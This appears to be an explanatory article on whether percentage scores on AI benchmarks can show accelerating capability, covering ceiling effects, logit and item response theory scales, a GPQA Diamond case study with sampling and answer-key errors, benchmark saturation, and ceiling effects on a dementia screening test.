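# Can benchmarks with percentage scores show whether AI capability is accelerating?

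## Percentage scores, latent ability and the meaning of acceleration

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run an AI model on the set and publish its percentage score, the share it gets right. There are benchmarks for school mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, web browsing and many other subjects. People who argue about how fast AI is improving often plot the scores against the models' release dates, and some look for acceleration, an increase in the rate of improvement. One reason to look for it is that AI systems might take over AI research and so speed up their own development. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes watching for such an acceleration as a bend in the trend of capability.

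Such a bend is hard to detect in percentage scores because they stop at 100%. A model that scores 90% can gain at most ten more points, so a curve of scores has to flatten near the top however quickly the models improve. People who test humans have long called this a ceiling effect. They usually deal with it by assuming that an ability with no upper limit lies behind the scores, and using a statistical model to infer that latent ability. This method requires further assumptions, and a small numerical example shows most of them.

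### Two paths through one benchmark

Suppose the best model today scores 50% on a benchmark, a better one appears every six months, and we measure ability in logits. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% is therefore 0 logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Half-years elapsed | Steady path: ability | Steady path: score | Accelerating path: ability | Accelerating path: score |
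|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 7 | 99.9% |

On the steady path, ability grows by one logit every half-year, and the score gains about 23, 15, 7 and 3 points. On the accelerating path, ability grows by 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 logits in successive half-years, and the score gains about 23, 19, 6 and 1 points. Someone who saw only the scores would report a slowdown in both cases, and a sharper one on the accelerating path.

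The steady path ends with one wrong answer in 56, and the accelerating path with one in about 1,100. But on a benchmark of 200 questions, that is the difference between three or four errors and probably none. Sampling error near 100% therefore makes the two paths harder to tell apart in practice, in addition to the difficulty caused by the shape of the curve.

The distortion is reversed at the bottom of the range. If the steady path starts four logits lower, the scores are 2, 5, 12, 27 and 50%. Progress on the benchmark appears to accelerate, though ability has again grown by one logit every half-year.

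### What the curve adds to the trend

The table rests on an assumed link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. Here it is the logistic curve:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the score rises around b. When ability equals difficulty the score is 50%. (The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.) Ho and colleagues apply an S-curve of this kind to whole benchmarks and describe three stretches of it. Far below the benchmark's difficulty a model scores no better than chance, near it the score grows roughly in proportion to ability, and far above it the score sticks at or near 100%. AI models cross the middle stretch so quickly that a single benchmark shows little of any long-run trend, which is why these researchers join many benchmarks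 on one scale.

Now let ability change over time, and write θ′ for its speed and θ″ for its acceleration. Differentiating the curve once gives the speed of the score:

p′ = a·p(1−p)·θ′

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. With a = 1, an ability that is growing by one logit per half-year therefore moves the score at 25 points per half-year when the score is 50%, at 9 when it is 90% and at 1 when it is 99%. Differentiating again, and remembering that p(1−p) is itself changing, gives the acceleration of the score:

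p″ = a·p(1−p)[θ″ + a(1−2p)(θ′)²]

Everything outside the square brackets is positive, so whether the score curve bends up or down depends on the sign of the expression inside them. That expression contains the acceleration of ability, θ″, and a term that comes only from the shape of the link function. If ability grows steadily, θ″ is zero and only the shape term remains. This term is positive for scores below 50% and negative for scores above 50%, so steady growth in ability looks like acceleration below 50% and slowing above it.

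For the raw score to accelerate above 50%, ability has to accelerate by more than the shape term takes away:

θ″ > a(2p−1)(θ′)²

This condition is hard to meet. With a = 1 and a speed of one logit per half-year, θ″ has to exceed 0.46 at a score of 73%, 0.76 at 88% and 0.9 at 95% (in logits per half-year, per half-year). At 95%, the speed of ability must be rising fast enough to nearly double within six months just to keep the score on a straight line. The threshold also grows with the square of the speed, so an ability that has already sped up needs a larger θ″. The accelerating path in the table follows the curve θ = 0.75t + 0.25t², with t in half-years, so its θ″ is a constant 0.5. That is enough only until the score reaches about 69%, before the first half-year is over. At 92%, the threshold is about 2.6, five times the path's actual acceleration.

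Raw scores still support some inferences about ability. If a score above 50% keeps rising in a straight line, ability must be accelerating on the logit scale to offset the negative shape term. For example, scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% correspond to 0, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20 logits, so each ten-point gain requires a larger increase in ability than the last, and a score of 100% would require infinite ability. Below 50%, a score whose growth is slowing implies that growth in ability is slowing too. But a score that slows above 50% or speeds up below it doesn't show whether ability is accelerating, because the S-curve produces this pattern even when ability rises at a constant rate.

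Experimental psychologists found a closely related asymmetry in the study of memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered experiments that use the probability of a correct response to compare how fast recall declines in two conditions. If the curve from memory quality to the probability of recall is known to flatten towards the top, a difference between conditions that widens at high probabilities also widens in the underlying quantity. If the difference narrows there, the underlying difference may narrow, stay constant or widen, depending on the exact curve. Loftus concluded that if the curve is known only to be S-shaped, the only safe results are those in which the order of the conditions changes. The one-sided inferences above therefore depend on knowing where the curve bends, and for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions, we have no particular reason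 to expect the bend at exactly 50%.

### Item response theory

Using a single curve for a whole benchmark is a simplification. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for human examinations, fits a separate curve to each question, using the full record of each examinee's answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats every AI evaluation as a table with systems in the rows, questions in the columns and results in the cells. The table it describes for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, covers 134 systems and 500 questions. In most such tables, each cell records only whether the answer was right or wrong, as in a school exam. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that human testing and AI benchmarking face the same problem of inferring ability from these responses.

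Most published benchmark results average the cells in a row. According to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, even this plain average relies on a theory, classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative about capability. IRT replaces the equal weighting with an explicit model.

The model comes in three common forms, which Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, sets side by side. In the one-parameter form, also known as the Rasch model, questions differ only in difficulty, b. The two-parameter form lets them differ in discrimination, a, as well. The three-parameter form adds a floor, c, for the chance that someone of very low ability gets the question right anyway, for instance by guessing among four options:

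p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter form, and also holding a equal across all questions gives the one-parameter form. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's recurring survey of what schoolchildren know, uses the three-parameter form for multiple-choice questions (NCES, *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, 2008).

Harris works through a question with a = 1.12, b = 1.21 and c = 0.12, for a test taker whose ability is 1.0. Ability minus difficulty is −0.21. Multiplying by 1.7 and by 1.12 gives −0.40, and e^0.40 is 1.49. Dividing 0.88 (1 − c) by 2.49 (1 + 1.49) gives 0.353, and adding the floor of 0.12 gives 0.473. About 47 out of 100 people with this ability should therefore answer correctly. The figure would be 40% without the floor, and 41% if a were also set to 1.

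For the same question, the chance of a correct answer at abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 20, 47, 84, 97 and 99.6%, so equal steps in ability bring gains of about 27, 37, 13 and 2 points. The floor also moves the S-curve's bend from 50% to halfway between c and 100%. The bend is at 56% for this question and at 62.5% for one with a floor of 25%. A multiple-choice benchmark score that is still accelerating somewhat above 50% may therefore reflect only steady growth in ability.

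In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the properties of the questions beforehand, so a computer program searches for the values of both that best reproduce the table of answers. LOGIST, the program that Harris describes, gives no ability estimate for a test taker with a perfect score and no difficulty estimate for a question that everyone answered correctly. If a model got everything right, a higher ability always fits its answers slightly better than a lower one, so the search never settles on a value. IRT removes the ceiling from the scale, but it can't recover differences in ability that don't show up in the answers.

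Benchmarks age in much the same way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (July 2026) models how, as systems improve, the easier questions in a fixed set stop separating them, and concludes that a high score can become less informative even when the marking is faultless. The process ends in saturation, when the best scores are so near the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer tells leading models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) cautions against reading saturation as mastery of the task, since it often reflects only the loss of measurable gaps between the top models.

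In the one-parameter form of IRT, the number of correct answers determines the ability estimate, so two systems with equal scores on the same questions get equal abilities. In the other forms, it also matters which questions they got right. Jo and Wilson point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can then get different ability estimates. Converting scores to abilities with these forms can therefore change the order of some models as well as the gaps between them.

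### Ordinal and interval scales

Suppose a fitted statistical model has turned the scores into abilities with no upper limit. Finding acceleration then requires checking whether ability rose more from the second AI model to the third than from the first to the second. That comparison makes sense only if a unit of ability means the same thing all along the scale.

The standard terms come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order matters, so any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured, so only the unit and zero point can be changed, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stevens's test is that a scale is not an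 interval scale if it would serve its purpose just as well with all its values squared or cubed.

Acceleration fails to survive such treatment, as two short series show.

| Series | Values | Gains | Values after the change | Gains after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing, then squared | 1, 2, 2.8, 3.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.7 | 1, 4, 7.84, 12.25 | 3, 3.84, 4.41 |
| Accelerating, then logged | 1, 2, 3.5, 5.5 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0.69, 1.25, 1.70 | 0.69, 0.56, 0.45 |

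Squaring the slowing series makes it accelerate, and taking the logarithm of the accelerating series makes it slow down. The accelerating series is the start of the accelerating path from the earlier table with 1 added to every value, which an interval scale permits. Neither transformation changes the order of the models, so if the scale captures only order, both conclusions are equally good. Some order-preserving transformation can turn any rising series into a straight line.

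Ceilings are only the most visible case of this. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example without one. On a 100 km journey, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Whether the two increases count as equal depends on whether the driver cares about speed or time. The choice of scale also matters in statistical analysis, where Domingue et al. (2022) find that a regression whose assumptions don't match the scale of the outcome tends to produce spurious interactions, which are false findings that one variable's effect depends on the level of another.

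IRT does not supply the missing equal units, though early test theorists hoped it would. The number 1.7 in the formula brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve, which they believed to be the true one and the source of equal units of measurement. In *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, van der Linden dismisses the practice of including it as a relic. The Rasch model can be written with θ, as above, or with τ = e^θ, in which case the chance of success becomes τ/(τ + ξ), where ξ = e^b is the difficulty on the new scale. For any test taker and question, both versions give the same chance of success, so no amount of test data can provide evidence for one over the other. Yet on the steady path of the first table, θ rises in equal steps (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) while τ accelerates (1, 2.7, 7.4, 20, 55).

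According to van der Linden, every such rewriting preserves the order of the abilities, each test taker's rank within a given group, and the probability of success on each question. Curvature over time can change. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* and *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, two essays from 2026, make the same criticism of AI measures in particular.

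The logit scale is still a reasonable convention. In the one-parameter model, a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, easy or hard, and researchers can check this against the answers. But the answers can't establish that multiplying the odds by the same factor always represents the same gain in ability.

Acceleration is a rise over time in the rate at which ability grows on a stated scale, so a claim of acceleration that leaves out the scale is incomplete. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, states its choice of scale. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The study takes the logarithm of this length before testing for acceleration. On that scale, a horizon that doubles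 every few months is steady progress, and progress accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. If the horizon were measured in hours instead, steady doubling would already count as acceleration.

### Scores, ability and causes

Arguments about whether AI is accelerating often conflate questions about scores, ability and causes. Each question needs different evidence, and answering one confidently does not settle the others.

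We can calculate whether scores accelerated from a list of scores and dates, but the scores still have to mean what they appear to mean. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, contain errors such as ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys. When researchers removed these questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth place among eleven models to second. Flawed questions can therefore change how models rank, even though rankings are more robust than the sizes of the gaps between scores.

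Any conclusion about whether ability sped up also depends on the link function, the scale, and the assumption that the same ability produced the answers throughout. A model trained on the test questions can gain many points by recall, and no transformation of the scores removes that gain. The logistic curve converts it into a rise in θ, as it would any other gain. The rise is very large near the ceiling, where a few points correspond to a whole logit.

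The cause of a speed-up is even harder to establish. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of its four measures, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. But over the same few months, developers also let models use more computation per answer and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI does not claim to separate the effects of these changes.

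What to expect next depends on the cause of the acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats progress as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each of which grows fastest while it is new. The paper shows that this process produces a growth curve like the one in the time-horizon data, and that the exponential growth ends if no further breakthrough arrives. AI systems that improve their own successors would also bend the curve upwards. While the new technology is still spreading, an upward bend in measured ability is consistent with either explanation.

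## GPQA Diamond: what one benchmark can show as it nears its ceiling

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", because the questions are supposed to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, the benchmark's creators selected the 198 from a larger collection by keeping questions that expert validators answered correctly but no more than one in three non-experts did.

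The benchmark lasted unusually long, but Epoch AI now calls it "clearly saturated", and Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. Vals AI's archived list covers 138 models, including GPT-3.5 at 30.6% and the top scorer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 95.5%. Because a single tester produced all of these scores, they form a better series than scores collected from developers' announcements. The table below shows the leading model at intervals of about seven months. It also includes an earlier score, GPT-4's 38.8%, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gives as the best result when the benchmark launched in November 2023.

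| Model | Released | Score | Wrong answers out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 38.8% | 121 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 50.3% | 98.5 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 73.2% | 53 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 88.1% | 23.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 95.5% | 9 |

(Vals AI uses two kinds of prompt, and averaging them would explain the half questions. It also lists a small Mistral model, labelled February 2024, one question ahead of GPT-4o.)

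By September 2026, no model on the list had scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest score from any tester discussed here is the 96.3% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

### The same scores on six scales

Whether these scores show acceleration depends on the scale we convert them to. The next table gives the gain per seven months on six scales. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are fourteen months apart, so the first column of gains shows half the total for that period.

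| Scale | Mar 2023 – May 2024 | May – Dec 2024 | Dec 2024 – Jul 2025 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | Trend from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, points | 5.7 | 23.0 | 14.9 | 7.3 | slowing |
| Corrected for guessing, points | 7.6 | 30.6 | 19.9 | 9.8 | slowing |
| Probit | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | slowing slightly |
| Logit after correction for guessing | 0.41 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.07 | slowing, then steady |
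| Logit | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | steady |
| Log of the error rate, sign reversed | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.96 | accelerating |

All six scales show a speed-up in 2024, around the arrival of o1. After that, the results range from a sharp slowdown to an acceleration, depending on the scale. On the logit scale, the leading models gained almost exactly one logit every seven months.

Reading the raw score as ability assumes that a percentage point represents the same gain in ability anywhere between 0% and 100%. The correction for guessing, (p − 0.25)/0.75, assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. It multiplies every gain by the same 1.33, so it can't change whether progress appears to be accelerating. The correction does matter if we then convert the scores to logits. GPT-4's 38.8% is only about 14 points above the 25% expected from guessing,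 so its logit is much lower with the correction than without it.

The logit is based on a logistic curve between ability and score, and the probit on the cumulative normal curve, which approaches 100% more abruptly. The two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range but not at the top. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% adds 2.40 logits, and cutting it again to 0.1% adds 2.31. On the probit scale, the same cuts add 1.04 and 0.76. Tenfold error reductions at a steady pace therefore look like a slowdown in probits but nearly steady progress in logits.

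Using the logarithm of the error rate assumes that halving the errors is always the same amount of progress, whether from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. This is a natural choice for someone who cares about reliability, but it can make steady progress look like acceleration. If ability grows steadily in logits, the log error rate falls at a speed proportional to the score p, so it falls nearly twice as fast at a score of 95% as at 50%. This effect causes most of the acceleration in the last row, just as the flattening of the S-curve causes the slowdown in the first row.

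Another approach is to record when the best model first passes certain thresholds. Although this method uses only dates, its result depends on the thresholds, and choosing them amounts to choosing a scale. On Vals AI's list, the best score passed 70% in December 2024 with o1, 80% in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 90% in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. The rise from 70% to 80% took a little over three months and the rise from 80% to 90% took about eight, which suggests a slowdown. If the thresholds are instead 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75%, each halving the remaining errors, the intervals are about eight and a half, five and seven months, with no clear trend. The method also discards information, because it ignores how far a score exceeds a threshold, and o1 passed 60% and 70% in one jump.

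The verdicts also depend on who ran the test. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a page that collects developers' own results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, about two questions below Vals AI's figure. Using that score instead reduces the last gain from 1.04 to 0.80 logits and the last fall in the log error rate from 0.96 to 0.73. The logit series is then slowing, and the fall in the log error rate is no longer accelerating at the end.

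Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs and found that most agree closely. But small differences in scores matter more near the ceiling. Anthropic reports a score of 94.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, while Vals AI lists 90.2%. That four-point gap equals 0.57 logits, or about four months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

### Sampling error near the top

Even with one tester and one agreed scale, 198 questions can't measure the best models precisely. The standard error of a percentage score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). Near any given score, the logit changes 1/(p(1−p)) times as fast as p does. Multiplying the two gives:

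standard error of the logit ≈ 1/√(n·p(1−p))

For a score of p on n questions, the standard error in logits is 1/√(n·p(1−p)). With 100 questions, this is 0.20 at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, it is 0.14, 0.33 and 0.71. Near the ceiling, n·p(1−p) is roughly the number of wrong answers, so precision depends on how many questions a model gets wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine errors give a standard error of about a third of a logit. Measuring it as precisely as GPT-4o is measured would take more than 1,100 questions of the same kind.

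The UK AI Security Institute's version of *GPQA* gives a standard error beside each score. Most published charts of leading models leave out standard errors, and the differences between the scores they show can be tiny. On Vals AI's list, the top 21 models are within seven and a half questions of each other.

Acceleration is harder to measure than ability because it takes at least three scores. One way to estimate it is to subtract the gain between o1 and Grok 4 from the gain between Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This uses Grok 4's score twice, so its error counts double. The result is 0.04 logits with a standard error of 0.58, which is compatible with steady progress, a marked slowdown or a large acceleration.

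How good would Gemini 3.1 Pro have had to be for the acceleration to stand out? With two wrong answers instead of nine, its last gain would have been 2.6 logits, more than twice the one before. But two errors are so few that the standard error also grows, and the difference would still have been less than two standard errors from zero. It would have taken a single wrong answer out of 198. (These figures treat the models' errors as independent. All the models answered the same questions, so they are only a rough guide.)

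The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is stronger because scores were then in the middle of the range. Progress went from 0.23 to 1.00 logits per seven months, a difference of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.28. But the size of the speed-up depends on how GPT-4's score is dated. Each model is dated by its release, which for GPT-4 was March 2023. Using the benchmark's publication in November 2023 instead shortens the first interval from fourteen months to six, which raises the early pace to 0.54 logits per seven months and reduces the speed-up to 0.45, with a standard error of 0.39. The 38.8% also comes from a different tester, although Vals AI copied the original prompts as closely as it could. GPQA Diamond therefore gives decent but not conclusive evidence of a speed-up around the first reasoning models.

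### Errors in the answer key

All of these calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If some of the answer keys are wrong, a model loses marks for answering those questions correctly, and the maximum attainable score is lower. If d is that maximum, the logit becomes ln(p/(d − p)). A score of 94% is 2.75 logits if d is 100%, but 4.54 if d is 95%. Wrong keys on one question in twenty can therefore shift a model's estimated ability by about 1.8 logits, or roughly a year of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

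Suppose six of the 198 questions have wrong answer keys, so that the maximum score is 97%. The gains from May 2024 on are then 1.05, 1.17 and 1.83 logits, instead of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.04. The same five scores on the same scale now show an acceleration. The result depends on the number of bad questions, so we need to know how many there are.

In a post on a New York University website, one of GPQA's creators estimates how many Diamond questions are sound. Pairs of experts tried each other's questions, and on the full collection they agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. The team then read the experts' explanations and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had clearly made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreements raises the rate to 74%. The Diamond set is cleaner because it includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly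 while the other made a demonstrable mistake. But an expert can pick the answer marked correct for a bad reason, so the author puts the share of sound Diamond questions between 74% and 100%. The author guesses that it is near the top of that range, but says this is only an intuition.

Outside audits have not settled how many of GPQA Diamond's answer keys are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks 19,164 questions from many benchmarks by how strongly models' answers suggest that the answer key is wrong. It flags 874, including 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covers, a slightly lower rate than average. These flags are not confirmed errors, and the study assumes that GPQA's keys are right. On the flagged questions, weak models answer almost at random, while stronger ones settle on the same plausible option that the key marks wrong. A wrong key would produce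 this pattern, but so would a tempting wrong option, which GPQA's writers set out to include.

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) flagged questions that stronger models didn't answer more accurately than weaker ones. They tested three groups of six models, sampling 20 answers per question from each model. GPQA had the highest share of flagged questions among six benchmarks, at 48 to 58%, compared with 4 to 8% for MATH. A flagged question isn't necessarily broken, because a good distractor can make a middling model do worse than a weak one. Two of the three groups also contained only models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

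Two less well documented audits report worse problems. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026) puts the defect rate of GPQA Diamond at 26% or more. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* summarises another audit, which found that up to 12% of questions across several benchmarks were broken and that top models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions.

The models' scores make it hard to accept the larger figure, 26%, as the rate of wrong answer keys. It would mean about 51 bad questions, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions in the whole benchmark. If all 51 had a wrong answer key or no correct answer, the model would have to match the key on at least 44 of them. It could do that if it had seen the answers in its training data. Alternatively, most of the defects could be harmless, such as clumsy wording.

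Models may also raise their scores by getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. The NYU post describes a physics question that contains two mistakes but that a physicist could still answer as the writer intended. According to the post, once scores pass the share of sound questions, further gains increasingly measure how well models anticipate such errors. A model could then exceed the supposed maximum without any gain in scientific ability, so we can't simply infer the attainable maximum from the best score so far.

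### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

GPQA Diamond's fate is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025. Its measure of saturation compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty of that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score)/(standard error of the difference)

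S is 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. The study found S of at least 0.7, which it classes as high or very high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and of at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a joint regression, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

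GPQA Diamond's saturation label for late 2025 depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study's formula replaces the number of questions with its square root in that calculation. The study lists the top five scores of late 2025 as running from 87.7% down to 82.9%. With 198 questions, the formula gives an S of 0.88, which is high saturation, while using the ordinary standard error gives 0.16, which is low. In the study's own checks, switching between these two options barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. By September 2026, the top five scores on Vals AI's list were within 1.5 points of each other, and S had risen to 0.97 with the study's formula and 0.64 with the ordinary standard error.

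A high S also doesn't require scores near 100%. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, has an S of 0.99 with its best models at about 79%. The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are tied well below the ceiling and a better generation may separate them again. The top GPQA Diamond score on Vals AI's list has been flat since February 2026, and no transformation of the scores changes that. If models had kept gaining a logit every seven months, the best would have missed three or four questions by September. A steadily improving model could still lose nine questions' worth of marks only if several more answer keys were wrong than the benchmark's creator guessed. So either the set has that many flaws or progress on this kind of question slowed, and we can't tell which from the scores.

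### Estimating ability from correct answers

Even when a model answers every question on a benchmark correctly, its transcripts record its reasoning and any tools it used. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these transcripts reveal differences that the scores no longer show.

The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as a reference for predicting the next. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all got it right. The researchers set aside the harder questions and fitted an IRT model to them to estimate the "true" abilities. They then gave the prediction methods only correct answers to the saturated questions, so the score carried no information. They predicted the abilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding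 and cybersecurity. GPQA Diamond was one of three science benchmarks.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and the results are converted to the ability scale. Its mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time or used simple features such as their length had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was reliably better than the baseline.

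Pairwise judging helped mostly outside science, GPQA's field. It cut the error from 2.14 to 0.14 in coding and from 1.39 to 0.26 in cybersecurity. In science the error fell from 0.65 to 0.21, which was not a significant improvement. Hiding the models' written reasoning raised the error of science predictions from 0.27 to 0.94, and developers of closed models usually withhold that reasoning. Without it, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried, but only in coding.

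The most important result for detecting acceleration is that the method missed a jump in ability of the kind a test for acceleration is supposed to find. When the researchers went back to early 2025 and predicted the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, the judges placed them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text only halved the error. The method learns from older models how transcripts relate to ability, and that relationship did not hold for the new models.

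### The usable range

On a four-option benchmark with 198 questions, a test for acceleration has its best chance at scores of roughly 45 to 90%, where the standard error of the logit, after correcting for guessing, stays within about 0.25. It is about 0.24 at 45%, 0.19 at 60% and 0.25 at 90%, then rises to 0.33 at 95% and 0.51 at 98%. Low scores are uninformative too, because many of the correct answers are lucky guesses, and at 30% the standard error is about 0.70. Errors in the answer key also matter less in the 45 to 90% range. For example, lowering the maximum score from 100% to 97% changes the logit of a 50% score by only 0.06.

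The leading models were in this range for about eighteen months, from GPT-4o in May 2024 until Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If we measure ability at the start, middle and end of such a period, progress has to be about twice as fast in the second half as in the first for the difference between the halves to reach two standard errors. GPQA Diamond could therefore have shown a doubling of speed within those eighteen months, assuming the corrected logit is the right scale, but an increase of 20 or 30% would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

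Newer, harder benchmarks have not necessarily lasted longer. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, rose from under 2% at its launch in November 2024 to 94% by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Part of that increase may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI found that correcting the problems raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

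Scores approached the ceiling even faster on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects. OpenAI reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that its automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken. Faster progress shortens a benchmark's usable life, so a real acceleration leaves fewer model releases with which to detect it.

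## A dementia screening test: ceiling effects in studies of change

Ceiling effects also arise in research on ageing, where most subjects start near the maximum score and decline from it instead of improving towards it. Researchers want to know how fast people decline, whether the decline speeds up and who declines fastest. Their most widely used test is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a series of questions with an overall score from 0 to 30. Philipps (2012), in *Prise en compte de la curvilinéarité des tests psychométriques*, a French thesis on this test, explains that a healthy person should answer every question easily. In the general-population samples that Philipps analysed, most scores lie between 25 and 30 and very few are below 15.

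The cognitive loss behind a one-point drop therefore depends on the starting score. According to Philipps, going from 30 to 29 reflects a much larger loss than going from 12 to 11. The S-curve flattens near the top, as it does on an AI benchmark, so a large loss of ability there lowers the score by only a few points.

Suppose the expected score is 30·σ(θ), where θ is ability and σ is the logistic curve used earlier, and two groups each lose one unit of ability. The group with more schooling falls from θ = 3 to 2, and its average score drops from 28.6 to 26.4. The group with less schooling falls from 2 to 1, and its average drops from 26.4 to 21.9. The second group loses about twice as many points, so education seems to protect against decline even though both groups lost the same amount of ability. The curve also makes a steady decline look as if it is accelerating. Someone whose ability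 falls from 3 to 0 at a constant rate loses 2.2 points over the first unit, 4.5 over the second and 6.9 over the third.

### How a difference in level becomes a difference in speed

The standard tool for such data is the linear mixed model, which gives each person their own starting level and slope, scattered around the population's averages. With one risk factor x, a simple version is:

score = β₀ + β₁t + β₂x + β₃xt + u₀ + u₁t + ε

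Here u₀ and u₁ are the person's deviations from the average level and slope, and ε is measurement error. β₂ is the effect of the risk factor on level and β₃ is its effect on the speed of change, so to learn whether education slows decline, a researcher tests whether β₃ is zero. Clouston, Hanes and Smith (2026) note in *An exploration of sources of bias in population models of cognitive aging* that epidemiologists still often use models with linear slopes.

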